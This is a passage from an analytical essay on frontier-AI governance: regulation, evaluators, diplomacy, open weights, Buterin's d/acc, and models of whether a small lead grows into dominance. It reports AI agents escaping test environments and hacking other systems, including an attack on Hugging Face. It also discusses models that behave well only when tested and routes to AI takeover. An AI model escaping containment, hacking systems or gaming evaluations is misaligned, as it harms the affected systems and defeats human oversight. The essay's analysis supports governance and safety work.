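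The Commission may soon use these powers. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters on 4 December, the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because AI agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act may not cover those tests, because it exempts research (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). If they are right, Europe can supervise the models companies sell but not the unreleased ones that have caused some of the most serious trouble.

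The American government has intervened more abruptly and less systematically. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and selectively permitting their release, "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. This shows that a government can quickly keep a frontier model out of use. But companies can't plan for rules they don't know, and outsiders can't judge whether officials acted for safety or other reasons.

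American states have relied more on disclosure and the courts. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The case will be an early test of whether a company can be held liable for what its agents do during internal testing. New federal legislation may follow now that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress, though *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) notes that it would still need President Trump's signature.

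Some outside supervision already happens inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

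This is better than testing a finished model from outside for a few weeks, because the evaluators can see how a company trains and uses its models before release. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. Examiners have a legal right to enter a bank, and their agency can order it to change what it does. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and its main sanction is to publish what it finds.

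### Diplomacy since September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring governments together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

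The official page listed 22 signatories at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Some people counted 22 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China, which lead AI development, had not signed, nor had the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The Call had wide support, but it did not commit its signatories to any particular law.

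On the day of the launch, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. A day later, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, and the first two asked for international rules. According to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected the call for international rules, saying that worries about control were no reason to pause development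 or "to constrain it with new global governance structure".

China's position is less clear. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against forming technological cliques and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He urged governments to promote open-source models, which are hard to supervise because no regulator could recall them. But the next day, President Xi Jinping said on a visit to Washington that AI development should always stay "under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

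The United States is more willing to deal with China directly. On 20 September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials and kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Before the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that the governments would also share methods of testing AI through a new dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A warning from one government could help the other contain an escaped system, but the channel doesn't oblige either of them to stop a dangerous project.

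Other agreements are also voluntary. On 9 November ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Six countries also signed, including France and Canada. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked enforcement power. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to exchange methods for testing AI, in a statement that explicitly excludes legal obligations (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain plans to use its G20 presidency to pursue a single set of global safety standards.

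### Tests that miss the danger

A regulator that relies on tests can approve a dangerous model. If a model does something disastrous once in a million runs, a thousand tests have about a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand cases. Running more tests would help catch such rare failures, but it would not expose a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them.

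Supporters of supervision reply that a licence needn't depend on good behaviour in tests. A regulator could approve a model because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, which was METR's main reason for rating the risk from Anthropic's models as low. The regulator could also require the company to monitor the model in use and keep it away from sensitive systems.

This is a reasonable way to supervise today's models. Once models are too capable for it, a regulator doing its job would have to refuse further licences until somebody found better evidence of safety, so supervision would become a halt. The safety of supervision therefore depends on whether officials would refuse some of the richest companies in the world when the tests showed nothing wrong and a foreign rival was close behind.

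### Regulators who serve the industry

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they supervise, which economists call capture. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators would be at least as dependent, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition also gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules. The two groups their panel considered most responsible for safety could then fail together.

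Capture can also produce rules that are too strict for everyone except the largest companies. When Altman recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023, critics suspected that he wanted to burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. Governments can reduce this problem by requiring licences only for the most expensive training runs, which small developers can't afford.

Lax regulation is harder to prevent. Funding regulators well enough to hire experts helps, and so does letting outside evaluators publish their findings, so that officials can't quietly ignore a bad result. Having several regulators also helps. If the American government approved a model that it should have refused, the European Commission could still keep it off the European market. But a second regulator can't do much about a system that a developer uses only in its own laboratory in another country.

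### Racing, and companies that slow down together

A country that supervises its developers may fall behind one that doesn't. How far behind depends on what the regulator reviews. A one-month review before each release delays every model by a month, but the delay doesn't grow because the company can work on the next model in the meantime. The delays do add up if the review comes before each major training run and the company can't use the time for something else. A developer that starts four such runs a year would lose four months every year. A six-month lead, which Scher and colleagues estimated the United States had over China in 2025, would be gone in a year and a half. Reviews before training runs would do most to prevent loss of control, but these delays give countries the most reason to avoid them unless their rivals accept them too.

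Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and ABC News reported that Altman had also slowed OpenAI's development. Voluntary restraint is fragile because any company can gain by abandoning it. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called in July for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development. Fortune described a slowdown that outsiders could verify and that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

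American companies may not be able to arrange this among themselves. Antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own, but it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust*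 (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pact but a much smaller one to binding supervision. If a law requires every developer to slow down, they don't need to agree on anything, and none can gain an advantage by quietly dropping out.

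## The case for spreading AI among many hands

A licensing system would leave the most capable AI with a few approved companies and the officials who supervise them. People who want to spread AI widely see this concentration as itself a danger. They argue that no group is trustworthy enough to hold a monopoly on superintelligence, that outsiders find faults which developers miss, and that rival systems can restrain a rogue AI or a would-be dictator. OpenAI's founders presented much of this case in 2015.

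### OpenAI's founding plan

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory, on 11 December 2015. It would encourage its staff to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. The founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small group would have superpowers that others lacked. Altman said that most people are good and together restrain the few who are not, and that many AI systems would probably stop the few bad actors in the same way. He expected OpenAI's technology to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said everyone would be able to use it, not just Google.

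People can contain a villain like Dr Evil because no individual is much stronger than the rest and most people don't want to hurt their neighbours. Neither condition necessarily holds for AI systems.

### Alexander's and Bostrom's replies

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered six days later in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined one developer who wants to work out how to control a superintelligence before running it, and another who doesn't care. If the careful developer publishes everything, the careless one can run the system while the careful one is still working on safety, so the most careless person in the world decides when it is first run. Alexander accepted that openness also stops a single owner from gaining too much power, but thought this benefit mattered mainly if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. If the first superintelligence became far more capable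 within days, other people's copies of its weaker predecessor would not restrain it.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is more sympathetic. He expected most short-term effects of openness to be good, and thought developers should probably share their safety methods and declare their goals. Sharing source code and scientific results worried him more because it brings competitors closer together. A project with a twelve-month lead can spend nine months making its system safe and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to two months, it must skip most of that work or lose the race. He also recognised that openness makes it less likely that one project ends up controlling everything.

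Alexander and Bostrom valued a lead in AI development because it could give a careful developer time to work on safety, while Musk and Altman feared that the leader could use its advantage to gain power. Nobody can be sure in advance whether the leader would do one, the other or both.

### How OpenAI's practice changed

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that OpenAI didn't have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the emails in 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its mission.

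In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm. That year it also held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for almost nine months, citing the risk of misuse. It sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing the weights, and launched GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing the model's size, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 it again published the weights of some models, but not those of its most capable ones.

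OpenAI can still say that it spreads the benefits of AI, because anyone with an internet connection can use its models. But OpenAI decides what users may do with the models and can withdraw access at any time, so this falls well short of what Musk described in 2015.

### Why not trust the most careful laboratory?

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) argues against letting any small group control advanced AI. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse, whereas a robot army would not. Guards let the Berlin Wall open, and soldiers have prevented nuclear wars by doubting their instruments. Distance and limited attention also used to protect people from their rulers, but AI can watch everybody at once. Buterin noted that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and feared that similar technology would let a political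 elite of 500, or a board of five, rule a country. Opponents of such a regime would have nowhere to regroup, so it might last forever.

He and Alexander argued about a current version of this problem in November 2026. Some campaigners want staff who think their AI company is reckless to resign and warn the public, a strategy they call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander objected to relying on it. He still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but wants to keep a fallback he calls Plan C, which essentially applies Bostrom's argument about leads. Companies that care about alignment would build as large a lead as they could, pause together when AI became really dangerous, and work on making one system safe. They would release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

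In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues against Alexander using a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing, between asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing to superintelligence because "we are the good guys" abandons the ideal of relying on asymmetric weapons, since every group believes it is the good one. If several laboratories followed Plan C, he argues, each would treat the others' progress as a threat. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also expects the pressure to keep a lead to reward secrecy and trusting ever fewer people.

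This is a good reason not to trust what any laboratory says about its own virtue, but it doesn't show that more equal laboratories would be safer. They would also race, and none would have time to stop and work on alignment. Buterin says he has only "medium confidence" in his view.

### Open weights

Supporters of open weights say that people should be able to own their AI. Alexander has fears about openness but sees the appeal. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he wrote that open models might determine whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". People who download a model can keep using it whatever happens to its developer, but nobody can stop criminals from doing the same.

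LeCun makes a similar argument about information. He expects people to learn most of what they know through AI assistants, so a few companies that owned all the assistants would have more influence than any newspaper owner. He wants open models that people in every country can adapt to their own languages and values. He also expects good AI systems to defeat bad ones, the way police deal with criminals.

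In July 2026, Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open weights, which 235 companies signed, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). They included Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and that depending on a few such models creates single points of failure. The attack on Hugging Face that month partly supports their argument, because the model mainly responsible was closed and unreleased. However, several signatories sell chips or cloud computing, and free models give people more reason to buy both.

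Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face and briefed the UN Security Council with Altman and Amodei in September 2026. In 2023, he told the US Congress that open models make companies more accountable and spread the economic gains.

Open weights help outsiders find faults. Højmark and colleagues could study unreleased versions of o3 only because they were working with OpenAI, but anyone with enough hardware could repeat their experiment on gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public. The comparison with open-source software, where many readers find and fix each other's bugs, is limited because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. A developer also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

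Anthropic replied to the letter that it had never called for a ban and that all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed", should undergo mandatory safety testing. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) called this position a ban in effect. The same rules would be harder for open models to meet. The developer of a closed model can pass a test partly by monitoring users and blocking dangerous requests. An open model has to be safe without those protections, even after someone has spent a few hundred dollars to remove its refusals. A regulator that accounted for this difference might approve a closed model and reject an open one with the same abilities.

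It is also unclear who would pay to train frontier models if everyone could get them for free. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* points to the internet, whose basic protocols stayed open while companies made fortunes from infrastructure and services. This shows that companies can profit from open technology, but not that whoever trains the models would earn enough to fund the training. If a company stopped publishing its weights, users would still have the old model but could not build its successor.

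### Other ways to spread AI

In his 2023 essay, Buterin uses "polytheistic AI" to mean that many companies should develop many AI systems, so that none becomes far more powerful than the rest. The weights could stay secret, because safety would come from the balance between systems. Buterin doubts that such a balance would last. Even if it did, he thinks people might end up as the systems' pets.

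Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, wants faster progress rather than a planned balance. He helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its supporters draw on thermodynamics to argue that civilisation grows by capturing and using more energy, and that markets direct this growth better than any central authority. They think regulators would slow progress and hand control of it to a few incumbents. Verdon's company, Extropic, designs chips meant to run AI on much less energy, which could make it easier for people to run powerful models themselves. But a free market can produce a monopoly, and e/acc has no mechanism for breaking one up.

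Some developers use blockchains (shared records that no single company controls) to organise AI work. On Bittensor, which began operating in 2021, participants called miners perform tasks such as running models, and validators score the results. The network pays both in its own currency. Similar projects pool private machines to train models. Anyone can join, but validators who hold more of the currency have more influence. Buterin saw the same problem in Carbonvote, an early poll of Ethereum's users that weighted votes by wealth, so a few rich holders dominated it.

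Buterin has also suggested physically splitting a model's weights between several jurisdictions, so that no single organisation controls all of them. EconoTimes calls this a "transparent sandbox". The arrangement is almost the opposite of open weights, because it would spread control by preventing anyone from running the model alone.

| Proposal | What it would distribute | What could stay concentrated |
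|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Use, study and alteration of finished models | Training compute, and the choice to publish the next model |
| Polytheistic AI | Frontier development | Control inside each company |
| Accelerationism | Freedom to build | Whatever the market concentrates |
| Blockchain networks | AI work and the income from it | Votes, in the hands of the largest holders |
| Split weights | Permission to run one model | Capability, in that model |

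### Buterin's alternative: defence first

Buterin's own programme, d/acc, puts defensive technology ahead of AI itself. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, the last meaning that people should speed up some technologies more than others. *My techno-optimism* describes four kinds of defence:

- Physical defence is mostly infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. Buterin expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war, so local supplies of essentials could save more people than missile defences.
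- Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that people around the world can make from public instructions.
- Cyber defence includes secure chips in phones, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove, for example, that they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are.
- Information defence helps people judge what is true. On the social network X, Community Notes displays corrections that users from across the political spectrum find helpful.

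Buterin's second essay, *d/acc* (2025), describes how this might work in 2042. A new virus appears, and a day after scientists sequence it, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Buildings already filter their air. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months without compulsion. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then take precautions that prevent two-thirds of the infections they would cause, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks.

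Buterin thinks decentralised societies need defence to be easy. When attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Switzerland gives its provinces much power and decides major questions by referendum, and he attributes its survival partly to mountains that are hard to invade. The open Eurasian steppe produced nothing similar. These are a few selected cases, and mountains have sheltered warlords as well as democrats, but the mechanism makes sense, because people who can't protect themselves need a protector, who may be hard to remove.

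Good defences also reduce the need to punish people. If computers were more secure, for example, governments would have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers. Buterin thinks decentralised groups are bad at punishment. He once advised a scheme in which Ethereum users decided how to divide money among projects. When he proposed letting them pay to reduce a project's share as well as raise it, many of them hated the idea.

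### What goes wrong when one part is missing

Buterin defends the combination by removing one part at a time. Without the emphasis on defence, people would spread powerful technology in a world where attack was easy. This might prevent a dictatorship by the group they feared most, but it would leave a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent control as everyone's protector. It would also do nothing to stop AI from disempowering people in general. Buterin makes this criticism of many enthusiasts for "decentralised AI", including some who use the d/acc label.

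Without decentralisation, the authority in charge may cause the danger. Buterin gives two examples from COVID-19. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and he thinks government-funded research may have started the pandemic. The first example is much stronger, because the origin of the virus is still disputed.

Giving up on acceleration would delay enormous benefits, and whoever cheated would pull ahead. Buterin concedes that restraint sometimes works for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons, but doesn't think it can work forever. Supporters of a halt could reply that they need it to last only until somebody solves alignment.

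Buterin doesn't think defence alone would keep people in charge of a superintelligence. He compares its owner to an eight-year-old who legally owns an adult slave. The adult could probably talk the child into signing a release. He would rather developers built tools that people direct than agents that act on their own. Later, people would connect their brains to computers and eventually merge with the AI. He admits that this gets weird, and the technology it needs may arrive well after superintelligence does.

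### The objection that there is too little time

One criticism of Buterin's first essay was that there is time to build all these defences if superintelligence is fifty years away, but if it is six years away, people also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this especially convincing, so in his 2025 essay he considered what rules he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years away.

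He would first make users liable for harm, which would encourage companies to build AI that does what its users intend. Because many users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service. More unusually, he would also extend it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. A power company would then have a strong reason to secure its control systems before anyone attacked them. If liability was not enough, he would support a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI.

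Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer does now. They would give people time to build defences against an AI that might take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust each other.

This is a reasonable answer, but it makes d/acc depend on governments when time is short. The slow adoption that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor is also a problem for d/acc. Millions of building owners would have to install air filters, and every hospital and power company would have to secure its computers, while an attacker might need only one weak target. AI can help people write secure software and design vaccines more quickly, but people would still have to install the software and take the vaccines.

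### Buterin and Verdon in 2026

Buterin and Verdon debated these questions on a podcast in March 2026, which the investment firm a16z re-aired in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). In the summary accompanying a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, e/acc means advancing progress as quickly as possible, while d/acc means taking more care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Both men oppose letting a few powerful institutions control AI. Verdon thinks slowing down would make such control more likely, whereas Buterin thinks moving fast without defences could also lead to it.

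Around the same time, according to Coinlive, Buterin said it would be safer to reach artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable.

A rough calculation supports Buterin. About 60 million people die each year, so even if advanced AI could prevent every death, a four-year delay would result in 240 million more deaths, or 3 per cent of the world's population. If we count only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than three percentage points. Everyone alive today would die before a four-hundred-year delay ended. Verdon could answer that four extra years might not make AI any safer. Buterin himself questioned whether humanity can choose the slower path.

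## Does a small lead grow into dominance?

AI systems can restrain one another only if they stay roughly comparable. Ten companies that start close together may not still be close when the first of them builds a superintelligence. This is the central objection to decentralisation, and Buterin has stated it as clearly as any critic of decentralisation, even though he would like a balance between many AI systems.

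### Three kinds of growth

In a 2024 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin distinguished three cases. If every AI system grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead gets further ahead. In the worst case, one project makes a sudden leap, perhaps by finding an algorithm that makes its computers a hundred times as effective. It uses this advantage to find the other possible improvements before anyone else, and takes over everything. He doubted that developers would "roughly stay within sight of each other".

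A simple equation covers the first two cases:

dC/dt = k·Cᵖ

Here C is a system's capability, treated as a single number, dC/dt is how fast it grows, and k sets the general pace. The exponent p describes how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. Suppose the leader starts with a capability of 1.1 and its rival with 1.0. The table shows their capabilities when kt reaches 0.9, where t is the time elapsed.

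| p | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.10 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

With p = 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays at 1.1. With p = 0.5, the ratio shrinks towards 1. With p = 2, the solution is C = 1/(1/C₀ − kt), where C₀ is the starting value. When kt is 0.9, the rival has reached 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the leader 1/(0.9091 − 0.9) = 110. Most of the change comes late, with the ratio rising from 1.2 when kt is 0.5 to 11 when kt is 0.9. Soon after that, the equation gives the leader infinite capability, which is impossible, so it must stop being true before then.

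The rival in this example never slows down, and follows the leader's path exactly after a delay that is nearly the same for all three values of p. The ratio depends on how much the leader's capability grows during that delay. For example, if capability grows tenfold a year, the leader is 1.8 times as capable as a developer three months behind. If growth speeds up to a thousandfold a year, the same three-month lag leaves the leader 5.6 times as capable. To keep the ratio at 1.8, the developer would have to cut its lag to one month. People who track the race in months could therefore see a steady lag while the leader's advantage in capability was growing rapidly.

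Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation from METR's data on task lengths. It puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's newer data suggest, the same lag would mean closed models can complete tasks 2.3 times as long.

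### Copying, leaks and limits

These illustrative figures leave out several things that help followers. Developers read each other's papers, hire each other's staff, and train their models on the outputs of better ones, a method called distillation. A leak or theft of the leader's model weights could wipe out its lead overnight. Physical limits also help followers, because a leader has to slow down as it gets close to those limits.

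Suppose that p is 2 and that the rival, besides doing its own research, copies enough to close a fixed fraction c of the gap in each unit of time. The ratio between the leader's capability and the rival's then shrinks as long as c is greater than k times the rival's capability, which is the rate at which the rival grows through its own research. Once that rate exceeds c, the ratio grows. Copying could therefore keep a race close for years and then stop being enough just as AI-run research sped up progress, unless AI sped up the copying as well.

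Capability also has many dimensions, so a system that scores five times as high on one measure doesn't necessarily have five times the power. The leader's rivals would have better technology than people have today, too. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises the AI 2027 scenario for giving the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a year later people have no good protection from engineered diseases. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

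He concludes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up. He sees this as a reason to spread the technology, because the size of the gap depends partly on what people do. He also thinks that if a single AI dominated and turned out to be misaligned, nobody would be able to respond. But this defence only works if the second-strongest AI isn't far behind, which depends largely on what happens once AI systems do the research themselves.

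### Would AI-run research speed up or fade?

Economists who study this question use a returns-to-research parameter, usually called r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes the same time as the last one. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

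Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, estimated in 2025 that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They thought AI-run software research had about a 60 per cent chance of producing more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of producing more than ten.

In the simplest version of the model, p equals 2 − 1/r, so these estimates can go into the earlier equation. The leader again starts 10 per cent ahead.

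| r | p | Leader's advantage once the rival has improved thirtyfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 7.9 |

The p = 2 example is more extreme than anything in Forethought's range. At the middle value, r = 1.2, progress accelerates but a 10 per cent lead grows slowly, reaching only 36 per cent by the time the rival has improved a thousandfold. At the top of the range, the lead soon becomes too large to close. The starting gap also matters a great deal. With tenfold yearly growth, a three-month lead would put the leader at 1.8 times the rival's level. If r were 1.2, that would grow to nearly eight times by the same point. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could therefore happen without producing a single winner, but it would be risky to count on that.

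The evidence for any particular value of r is weak. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated it for several kinds of software, and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. The Stockfish estimate implies that AI-run research would slow down, while the computer vision estimate implies that it would speed up. Nobody knows which field is the better guide to research on frontier models.

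The main objection to fast acceleration is that AI researchers need computers for their experiments, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of chips. In the simple model Cotra used, where labour and compute matter equally, twice the labour on the same chips produces only 1.4 times as much research. Progress would then accelerate only if the returns to research as a whole were above 2, rather than above 1. Experiments seem to be a large part of the work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research, with only a minority going to the final training of models it released.

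The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure this bottleneck, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. In their first analysis, labour replaced compute easily, which would allow an explosion. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour could hardly replace compute, which would prevent one. Those who expect an explosion reply that with better software each experiment needs less compute, and that very capable AI researchers would choose their experiments better. This is plausible for discoveries that show up in small models, but much less so for those that appear only at full scale.

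In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools. But in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of a roughly twofold speed-up to AI. The two studies measured different things, but it is now hard to argue that AI does not speed up AI research.

We can't infer from a doubled pace whether r is above 1. Automation could speed up research a lot at first, with the effect then fading, and the first year of that might look the same as the first year of an explosion. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see whether each gain in AI ability brings the next one sooner, without extra chips or staff. They would also need AI to be doing nearly all the work, which it doesn't do yet. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an AI research "intern" by September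 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI meets the second goal, people may learn what r is by observing automated research as it happens.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

The best recent measurement for general benchmarks comes from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he took each major open-weight model's score and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

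These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Over more than two years of fast progress, the gap has neither closed nor kept widening, which suggests that followers have been copying quite effectively.

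People who expected open-weight models to catch up with closed ones have been disappointed so far. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open-weight models approached the abilities of GPT-4 in late 2023, before GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o pulled ahead. DeepSeek V3 then matched GPT-4o in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, found that the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If they kept gaining on closed models at that rate, they would catch up in about eleven months. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* made a similar forecast, but Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that date.

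The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where a lead could do more damage. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported Epoch AI's October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened since July.

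Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, which does not make it better at anything else.

A lead of a few months can already be worth a lot. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model with similar abilities was available about five months after the announcement.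 They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see a free competitor. But if their account is right, for several months one company had an ability that no outsider could match. Anthropic used the time for defence, but another company might have used it to attack.

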